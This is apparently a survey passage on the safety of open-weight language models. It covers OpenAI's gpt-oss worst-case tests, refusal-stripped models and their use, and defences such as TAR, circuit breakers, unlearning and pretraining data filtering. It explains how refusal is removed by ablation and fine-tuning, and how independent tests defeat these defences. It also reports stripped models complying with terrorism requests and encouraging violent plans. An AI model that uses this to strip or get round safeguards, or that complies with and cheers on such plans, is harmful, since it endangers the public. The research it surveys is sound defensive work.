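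OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to review the method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. After the review, OpenAI added a test of unpublished laboratory protocols that the model could not have seen in training. It declined to rerun all its tests with the model making several attempts and keeping the best, because it had tried this on some of them and expected little gain.

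The researchers admit that they may not have reached the model's limit:

- Their training data was small and patchy. It had plenty of puzzles about codes and ciphers, for instance, but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.
- They gave the model simple tools, and other researchers have had better results with more elaborate ones.
- An attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data than by the fine-tuning that OpenAI tried.
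- Most of the tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and some results were uncertain by several points.

The comparison with other open-weight models was also uneven. OpenAI did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools, so it probably understated their worst case and overstated gpt-oss's lead, which it still judged to be small. The tests don't show how dangerous the other models, which were already public, could become with the same fine-tuning and tools.

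Scores also don't measure practical differences, such as how easy a model is to run. The 120-billion-weight version of gpt-oss fits on a single high-end processor, and the smaller version runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. A model that many people can run may add more risk than an equally capable one that needs a data centre.

The researchers also warn that if each release is judged only by what it adds, a series of open-weight models could reach the High level in small steps without any single release looking decisive. They recommend weighing absolute risk as well, and expect that even small open-weight models may reach that level if progress continues.

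A test of this kind also cannot prove that a model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The paper argues that developers should describe the attacker they assume by skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI specified several of these, which makes its result easier to interpret, but a group with more patience or better data might get further.

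### Tests of other open-weight models

Other developers had published little of this sort. When the FAR.AI researchers surveyed them in July 2025, Meta had reported checking whether Llama models would help with weapons but had given no methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 had a short section on compliance with requests about crime and fraud, and DeepSeek had published no safety tests of R1. As far as the researchers could tell, none of the three had tested a copy with its refusals removed.

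Tse and colleagues now call worst-case testing a necessary step before release. They reason that publishing a model's weights releases many possible models, since people may fine-tune, compress, merge or otherwise alter them. Tests of the original model therefore give only a lower bound on what the most dangerous version could do.

In July 2026, counter-terrorism specialists said they knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published the results of trying to remove the model's refusals. They overlooked gpt-oss, but such releases still seem to be very rare. Outsiders can do some of this testing, as with the fine-tuning test of Kimi K2.5, but only after a model is public.

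### How capable open-weight models are now

OpenAI's verdict applies to a model from August 2025, and newer open-weight models are stronger. DeepSeek reported that its V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, four months after GPT-5, beat GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests. But results that a developer selects tend to flatter its model. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that open-weight models overall lag the best closed models by six months to a year.

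OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a closed product it launched in July 2025, as having reached the High level in biology. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months in biology too, the best of them would have caught up with it between January and July 2026. This is only an extrapolation, because general tests may not track biological skill. Even so, a developer could no longer assume that its model would pass the test gpt-oss passed.

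In offensive cybersecurity the gap seems wider. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, days before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Its safety training did not stop it from trying to write attack code. As with gpt-oss, removing refusal would probably change little, because the model hardly refuses in this field and its skill is what limits an attacker.

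Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. The smaller models that people can run at home know less and make more mistakes. Most people who run a stripped model on their own machine therefore have one much less capable than the best open-weight models, although a company or criminal group could run a large one and sell access to it.

### Novices in a laboratory

Good scores on biology questions don't show that a model can help someone do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested whether models give such help in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus in a laboratory.

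About 5% of participants with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model users did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

Removing refusal does not add skill, so the trial gives a rough idea of what a stripped model of similar ability could do for a similar person. Given the usual lag, good open-weight models would reach that ability around mid-2026. The result suggests that such a model alone would not turn most novices into capable virologists, because much of the difficulty is in the physical work.

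The trial can't rule out a smaller benefit, because only about nine people across both groups finished the core sequence, too few to detect a moderate effect. It also didn't test stripped models, later models or people with laboratory training, who might get more from an assistant because they can spot its mistakes.

### Who uses stripped models

Nobody knows how many people use stripped models, because most of the use is private, but listings are easier to count. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story published by WXXI News, reported that one large model-sharing site listed over 6,000 models with their refusal direction removed, up from about 600 in 2024. Researchers at a counter-terrorism centre supported by the US government found that these now outnumber models on the site stripped by other methods.

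The tenfold rise shows that making stripped models has become much easier, but it is weaker evidence of how much they are used. The same model may be listed many times in different sizes and formats, and a listing may have thousands of users or none. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that the work once required a senior specialist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with a laptop worth about $400 can now do it.

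Many uses are legitimate. Li and colleagues found that the original Gemma became much less useful when a request contained cybersecurity vocabulary, so people who defend computer systems might want a stripped model. Schwartz also mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counter-terrorism centre, says law enforcement could use the models to simulate terrorist attacks. Another use is summarising criminal court documents.

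Some users object to the refusals themselves. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He compares a model to a search engine, which criminals can also use.

Reports of misuse are mostly anecdotal. NPR describes people on social media who say they made pornography with stripped models, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls received advice on removing a model's refusals. These accounts show interest and intent, but not whether the models gave correct answers or whether anyone came to harm.

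In a 2026 pilot, counter-terrorism specialists graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests connected with terrorism. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Models with their refusals intact often helped too. Across all the models, compliance rose from 17% when the request stated a harmful purpose to 42% when it claimed to be for research. Some malicious users may therefore be able to get help from an intact model by lying about their purpose, and for them a stripped model would mostly remove the need to lie.

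The same specialists count more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. The count covers all kinds of AI tools and doesn't establish that stripped models contributed to any of the deaths. NPR also notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence.

The larger fear is that people could use stripped models to build weapons of mass destruction, as one congressman warned after a demonstration to members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. No confirmed case has emerged, but that is weak reassurance, because developers have no record of private use and an attack may come to light long after it was planned.

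Hunter worries more about encouragement than about information. He describes stripped models that keep the cheerful manner of an ordinary assistant and congratulate the user on a plan to make a bomb, which could push an isolated person further towards violence. Multiplying compliance by accuracy would miss this harm, because encouragement could have this effect even if the instructions are wrong. The only evidence so far is Hunter's own observation, and nobody has measured how often models encourage users this way or whether it changes what people do.

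## Training refusal to resist removal

In the cases of refusal removal described so far, developers had trained the models to refuse in the usual way. Over the past several years, researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train refusal to survive tampering.

### Tamper resistance as a cost

No safeguard in the weights is permanent, so tamper resistance can only make removal harder. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) call a safeguard durable if changes to the weights cannot remove it, or if removal becomes significantly harder. They compare this to the rating of safes, where TL-15 certifies that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. The rating doesn't cover longer attempts or other tools.

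Researchers usually measure the price in training steps, where one step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. They can also count examples or money. The tamper resistance of a model with weights $\theta$ can be written as

$$R(\theta)=\min_{a}\ \{\,\text{cost}(a)\ :\ \text{harm}(a(\theta))\ge h,\ \ \text{ability}(a(\theta))\ge u\,\}$$

Here $a$ is a way of tampering and $a(\theta)$ is the resulting model. The formula gives the least effort needed to raise harmful compliance to at least $h$ by tampering while keeping general ability at or above $u$. Without the condition on ability, tampering that left the model agreeing to every request in gibberish would count as a success.

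The minimum covers every possible way of tampering, but a tester can only try some of them. If a tester tries 26 ways and the fastest that works takes 1,000 steps, an untried way might still work in 50. A test therefore gives only an upper limit on a safeguard's strength, which can be enough to prove that the safeguard is weak. This is one reason to expect independent testers to report lower resistance than a safeguard's developers do.

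Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether finding suitable training data would be a bigger obstacle.

### Who controls the later training

Some defences work only if the defender runs the later fine-tuning. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* describes one for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's machines. The company pairs eight harmful requests with the same refusal in advance. Each training update then minimises three penalties together. The first falls as the model learns the customer's examples. The second grows if the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply to the eight requests drift from the original model's. The third grows if the full wording of the refusal becomes less likely.

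The last penalty is there because a model can begin to refuse and then help anyway. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful examples, then measured how much probability it still gave to a refusing first word on each test request. The model went on to write harmful content for 52 of the 68 requests where that probability was between 0.6 and 0.9, and for 22 of the 32 where it was above 0.9.

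The researchers then fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples each. The models carried out an average of 95.08% of harmful coding requests without the defence and 23.05% with it. The defended models refused only 2.73% of harmless requests and scored 10.24 points higher than the undefended ones on a programming test.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can train without the two extra penalties. Hossain and colleagues point out that open-weight models therefore cannot rely on defences that act during later fine-tuning or that repair a model afterwards. Only a safeguard that the developer trains into the weights before release can protect a downloaded copy.

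### Simulating attacks during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which rehearses attacks while the developer still has the model. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. In each round that follows, the training procedure:

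1. takes the current weights and runs a short simulated attack on them, typically 64 steps of fine-tuning;
2. measures how well the safeguard works in the attacked version;
3. adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would leave a safer model.

The goal is to find weights that minimise

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

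The first term is the average penalty for unsafe behaviour after an attack $a$ drawn from the training set of attacks. The second keeps the model useful by penalising poor predictions on ordinary text and drift in the model's internal activity on that text. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these aims.

TAR treats the simulated attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because it is impractical to compute how every small change in the original weights would affect the end of a long attack. Suppose one weight is 2.0 and the attack moves it to 2.5. If lowering the attacked weight slightly would make the model safer, TAR lowers the original from 2.0 to, say, 1.9.

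The choice of penalty mattered a lot. An earlier method tried to make the attacker's training go as badly as possible, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that a model trained this way disrupted only the first few steps of the attack. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked version to spread its predictions widely over the possible next words, and the safeguard eventually held throughout the simulated attack. For refusal, they trained the attacked version to prefer a refusal to a harmful reply.

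They tested the knowledge version on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, using four-option questions on subjects close to weapons and hacking, where guessing scores 25%. The table shows accuracy before tampering and average accuracy after up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long. The last column shows accuracy on general-knowledge questions about other subjects.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Other subjects, undefended and TAR |
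|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

In biology, the other methods in the comparison returned to 61–66% after the same attacks. TAR resisted the attacks far better, but lost an average of 10.6 points on general knowledge.

The result for refusal was much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, the ordinary Llama 3 model gave harmful answers in 72.5% of tests on average, and the TAR model in 63.9%. TAR training also lowered the model's score on a ten-point test of conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack, a drop users would notice.

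The knowledge and refusal results may differ because the knowledge version is meant to remove knowledge from the model, while the refusal version is meant to preserve a habit. Tamirisa and colleagues also trained the refusal version for 100 rounds instead of 750, which could explain some of the difference.

Another defence, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, SEAM arranges the weights so that training on harmful examples pushes them in the opposite direction from training on ordinary ones. A step that makes the model better at harmful answers then makes it worse at ordinary tasks. In the formula for tamper resistance, SEAM targets the condition on ability, because harmful compliance can still rise but the model should become useless in the process.

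### Scrambling the activity behind harmful answers

Because refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, aimed instead at the internal activity that accompanies the harmful answer itself. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy to minimise

$$c_1\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h,h')\big)+c_2\,\lVert g-g'\rVert$$

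Here $h$ is the frozen copy's activity on harmful text and $h'$ is the new copy's activity on the same text. Training lowers the cosine similarity between them until they are at right angles. If $h$ is (3, 4) and training moves $h'$ to (4, −3), their dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the first penalty falls to zero and stops pushing them apart. In the second term, $g$ and $g'$ are the two copies' activity on ordinary text, which should stay the same. Training starts with all the weight on the scrambling term and ends with equal weight on both.

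A model that refuses harmful requests won't normally produce the activity that the method is meant to scramble. The researchers solved this by training on harmful replies without the requests. The safeguard should therefore act whenever the model starts producing such a reply, whatever the cause.

Zou and colleagues ran ten tests, nearly all of which used tricks in the prompt or interfered with the model's internal activity. With circuit breakers, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. When the testers wrote the opening of a harmful reply for the model, Llama's rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, so circuit breakers largely fixed the weakness caused by safety training acting on the first few words. Conversational ability barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00.

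None of those tests included fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model with circuit breakers, it gave harmful answers in 84.8% of tests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Zou and colleagues had added the safeguard as a LoRA adapter, which is a small change to the weights, so unsurprisingly another small change could undo it. The method makes a model much safer when used as released, but it adds little or nothing against someone who fine-tunes it.

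### Longer refusals and missing directions

Other defences address the refusal direction. One trains a model to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal across many words of the answer. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that models trained this way lost at most 10% of their refusals after directional ablation, while ordinary models lost 70% to 80%.

A developer can also cancel the refusal direction during safety training and still penalise the model whenever it fails to refuse, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. According to Young, one version cut the success rate of directional ablation on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, and another, which cancels the direction at random during training, reduced it by about 95%. Kuo and colleagues added a similar step to existing defences and reported smaller reductions, of 10% to 20%.

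This may work because models can have several mechanisms for refusal, and training could strengthen those that don't depend on the main direction. But it may not always do so. Young cites a study of a 7-billion-parameter model in which refusal occupied only a few dimensions after safety training against attacks.

Each of these gains is against the kind of tampering that the defence was prepared for. Hossain and colleagues ran their full set of attacks on hardened models, including a Llama 3 model that its developers had trained with simulated ablation of refusal. Only two of the hardened models did even partly better than the ordinary version, and the Llama 3 model was not one of them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper on safeguards for open-weight models, similarly calls resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete notion of tamper resistance.

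In decoy hardening, which Young also describes, the developer accepts that someone will remove refusal and trains the model so that most of its answers to hazardous requests will then be false. Casper and colleagues discuss the related idea of teaching a model specific false beliefs about dangerous procedures, but note that these beliefs don't reliably carry over to new situations and can disturb the model's other beliefs.

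### Dispositions from pretraining

If refusal is easy to remove because post-training adds it late, developers might do better to teach safe behaviour from the start. Safety pretraining does this by choosing or altering the text from which the model first learns. Safe behaviour learned alongside the model's abilities might be harder to separate from them than behaviour added at the end.

There is some evidence that safety pretraining makes refusal harder to remove. Young reports that, among versions of one model with 1.7 billion weights, the version trained with the full safety pretraining recipe was the most resistant to directional ablation. But the comparison covers only one small model, and it doesn't show how the model would respond to fine-tuning.

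Casper and colleagues are more pessimistic. Citing work by Maini and others, they conclude that filtering training data to shape simple propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not seem to make safeguards more durable, whereas filtering out entire scientific fields does seem to. Both accounts could be right, since a model might keep refusing after one direction is removed but still learn to comply from a small set of examples.

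The persona account also gives a reason to doubt that pretraining can make a disposition permanent. On that account, the network can still play characters who help with crimes, and fine-tuning can make the Assistant one of them again. Casper and colleagues suggest that running tamper-resistance methods during pretraining, or for much longer, might give stronger protection.

### What independent tests found

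Qi and colleagues retested two defences, the knowledge version of TAR and RepNoise. The TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, although the version of the paper that Qi and colleagues quote claimed up to 5,000. RepNoise pushes a model's activity on harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

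The retest used the developers' released models and only the kinds of attack the developers had claimed those models could withstand. Small changes in how the tests were run gave drastically different results, which sometimes contradicted the original claims. Results for RepNoise also varied widely between repeated runs of the same test. The original figures fell within that range, but in some cases the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence.

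Qi and colleagues conclude that a defence against deliberate misuse has to be judged by its worst case. Suppose a safeguard survives 80% of attempts on average, and each attempt is independent of the others. An attacker needs only one success, and someone who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of getting through at least once.

They did not retest TAR's refusal version, because Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only a marginal gain for it. Hossain and colleagues did test refusal. One of their hardened Llama 3 models had gone through TAR, and its worst harmfulness score after tampering was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. But its accuracy on a general knowledge test was about 18% before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 points of the loss, and wrong answers for the rest. A model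 that knows much less is less useful to an attacker, so the lower harmfulness score may partly reflect damage to the model.

Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models with 8 billion weights. Four barely changed the two chat models' average harmfulness after malicious tampering. Two others cut the Llama models' accuracy from 38–46% to under 10%, yet left their average harmfulness at 0.70 or higher. TAR lowered one model's average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

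Casper and colleagues found the same gap between claims and retests in the wider literature. Papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples, but independent testers had confirmed resistance to at most around several hundred steps. The defences that held up usually reduced the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably.

Kuo and colleagues found in May 2026 that safeguards built to withstand fine-tuning can fail against other kinds of tampering. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that removing refusal was not always harder in the newer model.

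### Does a modest cost deter casual misuse?

Someone can accept all of this and still think these methods are worthwhile. Locks don't stop professional burglars, but people fit them because most intruders aren't professionals. Qi and colleagues allow that the defences they tested may make attacks harder in some cases, even though they don't improve the worst case.

The best evidence for this reply comes from tests with weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues also tried a short fine-tuning run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful, and adjusted two defences to resist it. One defence lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama 3 base model. The other lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the Llama 3 chat model. Under full-strength attacks, every defended model scored at least 0.82. A separate hardened model also lost less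 refusal after fine-tuning on harmless data, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version.

These gains are useful to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents without checking every one for harmful content. The company wants to keep refusal and isn't trying to get around it, so modest tamper resistance can protect it from its own mistakes.

The comparison with locks works less well for removing refusal, because opening one safe doesn't open others of the same make, whereas one stripped copy can serve everyone who downloads it. Suppose a defence raised the cost of removal from $10 to $10,000. If 10,000 people then used the same stripped copy, the cost would average $1 each, and most of them would have paid nothing. Removal therefore has to cost enough to deter the most capable person willing to share a stripped copy, even if a lower cost would deter a casual user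 working alone. Thousands of stripped models are already on a public site, so there seem to be many such people.

Making refusal harder to remove might still matter in some situations. Few people may bother to strip an obscure model, and someone who wants to keep an altered model private has to do the work themselves. A defence that held for months could also protect a model until stronger ones replaced it, but several hundred training steps take far less time.

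Whether a modest defence is worth using also depends on how much it worsens the model for ordinary users. Circuit breakers barely changed Llama 3's conversational score and made the released model much harder to trick, so a developer has good reason to use them even though fine-tuning removes the benefit. TAR's refusal version lowered its model's conversational score by nearly two points out of ten and only slightly reduced what a determined attacker could get. Many users would probably switch to an unprotected rival with better answers.

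## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Besides training models to refuse, developers have tried to keep them from having dangerous knowledge at all. They either train a finished model to lose particular knowledge or leave text on the subject out of the initial training data. The two methods can produce similar test scores, but they differ greatly in how well they resist tampering with the weights.

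### Three models that give no useful answer

The earlier example compared a model that refuses a question about a virus with one that never learned the answer. A model that learned virology and then went through unlearning would also fail to answer, but the three models usually respond differently to further training.

| Further training | Refusing model | Unlearned model | Model that never learned |
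|---|---|---|---|
| None | Apologises | Gives a wrong or garbled answer | Gives a wrong or vague answer |
| On harmless text | May start to answer correctly | Often regains much of the knowledge | Stays ignorant |
| On text about the subject | Answers correctly | Recovers quickly | Learns gradually |

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared unlearning with filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained some models on text with the medical content removed, and another on ordinary text before applying unlearning. At first the unlearned model was much worse than the filtered ones at predicting medical text. When they then trained the models on medical articles, its errors fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved more gradually. This suggests that the unlearned model had probably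 kept its medical knowledge.

### Why unlearning usually hides knowledge

One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), shows how this can happen. It trains the model to minimise

$$\lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert g-g_0\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the model's activity at a chosen layer when it reads hazardous text, $u$ is a random direction of length 1, and $c$ sets how far along that direction the activity should go. The second term keeps the model useful by holding $g$, its activity on ordinary text, close to $g_0$, its activity on that text before unlearning. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

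Suppose that two virology passages produce the activities (3, 4) and (5, 1), and that training pushes both towards (10, 0). Later layers then receive nearly the same input for both passages and can't use the differences between them, so the answers become useless. But a small change that overwrites the activity is enough to lower the penalty, so training need not erase the facts themselves, which are spread over many weights in many layers. This resembles the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in their small models, and circuit breakers work in much the same way.

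Fine-tuning can undo unlearning without teaching the model anything about the subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites Deeb and Roger (2024) and Łucki and colleagues as showing that a few examples can rapidly restore unlearned abilities. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites the Łucki work as showing that cleverly worded prompts can sometimes recover the knowledge without any training.

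Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, measured the effect in current models. They applied nine unlearning methods to three recent open-weight models, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life sciences removed. On a four-option test of biology close to weapons work, where guessing scores 25%, RMU lowered one Qwen3.5 model's score from 83.2% to 44.1%, and the fine-tuning raised it to 78.3%.

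Instructions without any life science can't have taught the model virology, so most of that knowledge must still have been in its weights. Scores barely rebounded after some other unlearning methods were used on the same model, but those methods had removed little. The rebound was smaller on cybersecurity questions, where the RMU model's score rose from 27.5% to 40.6%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. Unlearning may therefore remove some knowledge permanently, but a low score immediately afterwards is weak evidence of how much it removed.

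### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, tested the alternative of never teaching a model the dangerous material. The training set had hundreds of millions of documents, and the researchers wanted to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Having a capable model read every document closely would have cost too much, so they built a two-stage filter.

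The first stage of filtering used a list of technical terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 specialist biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the collection without further checks. A small classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, then judged whether each remaining document as a whole was hazardous or merely mentioned biology. The classifier had learned from 198,184 examples, including hazardous documents and general biology that experts had labelled. It used about 0.83% of the computing needed to train the language model, and the entire filtering run took a day and a half on 80 processors.

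Each of the study's 6.9-billion-weight models was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens richer in instructions and specialist material. For the main filtered models, the researchers filtered the web text with only the list of terms and deleted every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total. In the last stage, they used the list alone again for one model and the classifier for the other. Using the classifier cut the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. The list is imprecise. According to Shilov and colleagues, the study's filter caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

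Testing whether a model lacked this knowledge turned out to be difficult. The researchers used the same public biology test as Jin and colleagues, WMDP-Bio, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They had stopped training when their unfiltered model reached 50%, so the test could hardly distinguish knowledge from good guessing. They made two stricter versions. One dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own.

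Both filtered models scored at about chance on the version with hidden options, and they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Circuit breakers, applied to the unfiltered model, did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version. On these results alone, a developer might prefer circuit breakers, which need no new pretraining.

### Hostile training and its cost

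The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the specialist biology documents, as an attacker might. They ran up to 10,000 training steps, covering about 300 million tokens, and repeated the attack four times in two forms. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps. The circuit breakers failed even when the fine-tuning text was harmless encyclopedia articles.

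Resistance here means only that the models stayed well behind on the subject. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover at least part of the knowledge, even from filtered models. Three hundred million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the models' pretraining data.

One attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour. Anyone who could afford this could also afford to run the attack for ten times as long, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms.

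The documents cost far more. Their makers say the WMDP project, which covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology and includes the tests, cost over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the data alone for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Even at $20,000, the data would cost nearly 150 times as much as the computing. Specialists must also collect and check it, and genuinely dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. With filtering, the obstacle therefore seems to be expert knowledge, which an attacker may not have, rather than computing, which anyone can rent.

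That obstacle has weak points too. Nobody has measured how good the texts need to be, so a cheaper, rougher collection might work nearly as well. An attacker who obtained a copy of someone else's dataset would pay only for computing. But such a dataset would itself be hazardous, because an attacker who has an accurate collection of weapons literature already has much of what they wanted from the model.

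### What the filtered models could still do

Filtered models can still use dangerous information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that another language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. A non-expert should find the questions hard without the abstract and easy with it. Given the abstract, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

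Circuit breakers interfered with this, so a filtered model with circuit breakers resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either safeguard alone. But none of the defences the researchers tested held up against fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may not add much for someone who can find the right passage, since they could read it themselves. That is fair when one passage contains the answer. But a novice who has forty papers and doesn't know which ones matter could gain a lot from a model that explains and combines them, and the test did not cover that case.

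The researchers also tried teaching the models false facts. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents to include errors, in one subtle version and one glaring version, and added both to the last stage of pretraining. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to exploit the tests, and that documents rewritten one at a time don't teach a coherent false belief.

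The models were small and performed worse than other open-weight models of the same size. O'Brien and colleagues say other attacks would probably extract more from them.

### Halving the biology data in gpt-oss

OpenAI tried milder filtering on a much more capable model, with a discouraging result. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company screened gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous material with filters built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether halving the data mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scored about the same on general tests and had been trained on the full biology data. They removed both models' refusals so that neither could lose points by declining to answer.

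The researchers expected o4-mini to do better than gpt-oss on biology, but it did not, and gpt-oss's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains. They also found the result possibly reassuring, since attackers might not gain much by giving the model more biology text after release.

The apparent contradiction with *Deep Ignorance* may arise because the two interventions removed very different amounts of text. Suppose each doubling of the biology text in pretraining adds two points to a test score. Halving the text then lowers the score by two points, which noise could hide. Removing 98% leaves one-fiftieth of the text, which is the same as halving it between five and six times, and lowers the score by about 11 points. Models learn a fact from a modest number of mentions, so removing half of them may leave a model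 knowing almost as much as before.

OpenAI's comparison was also less controlled. O'Brien and colleagues trained models that differed only in their data, while gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many other ways. OpenAI tested only the halving, so its comparison doesn't measure how well the filter for hazardous material worked. Because gpt-oss is a far stronger reasoner than a 6.9-billion-weight model, it may be able to work out from general biology some of what a weaker model would have to memorize. This possibility would be the most troubling for filtering, and neither study can rule it out.

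O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

### Larger models and finer filters

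So far, filtering appears to keep working as models grow, up to about 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with and without text on particular subjects. They measured a filtered model's ignorance as a compute ratio, which is 0.1 if the model predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary model did a tenth of the way through its training. On the filtered subjects, the ratio fell as the models grew, while on other subjects it stayed close to 1.

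They suggest that a small model improves on virology text mostly by learning how English works, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that and improves further by learning virology, so removing virology from its training data hurts its performance on that text more. Larger filtered models also held up better against a short run of hostile training, but every model got the same amount, about half a million tokens, which was a smaller share of the larger models' training.

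Rathi and Radford found a similar trend with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They used a classifier to label individual tokens, so that they could hide the medical ones and train on the rest. Most filters keep or delete whole documents, so if a news report about a war contains one sentence on an outbreak of disease, the filter must either delete the report or keep the sentence. Models can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short quotations inside English documents.

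The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the model matched an ordinary one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in other subjects.

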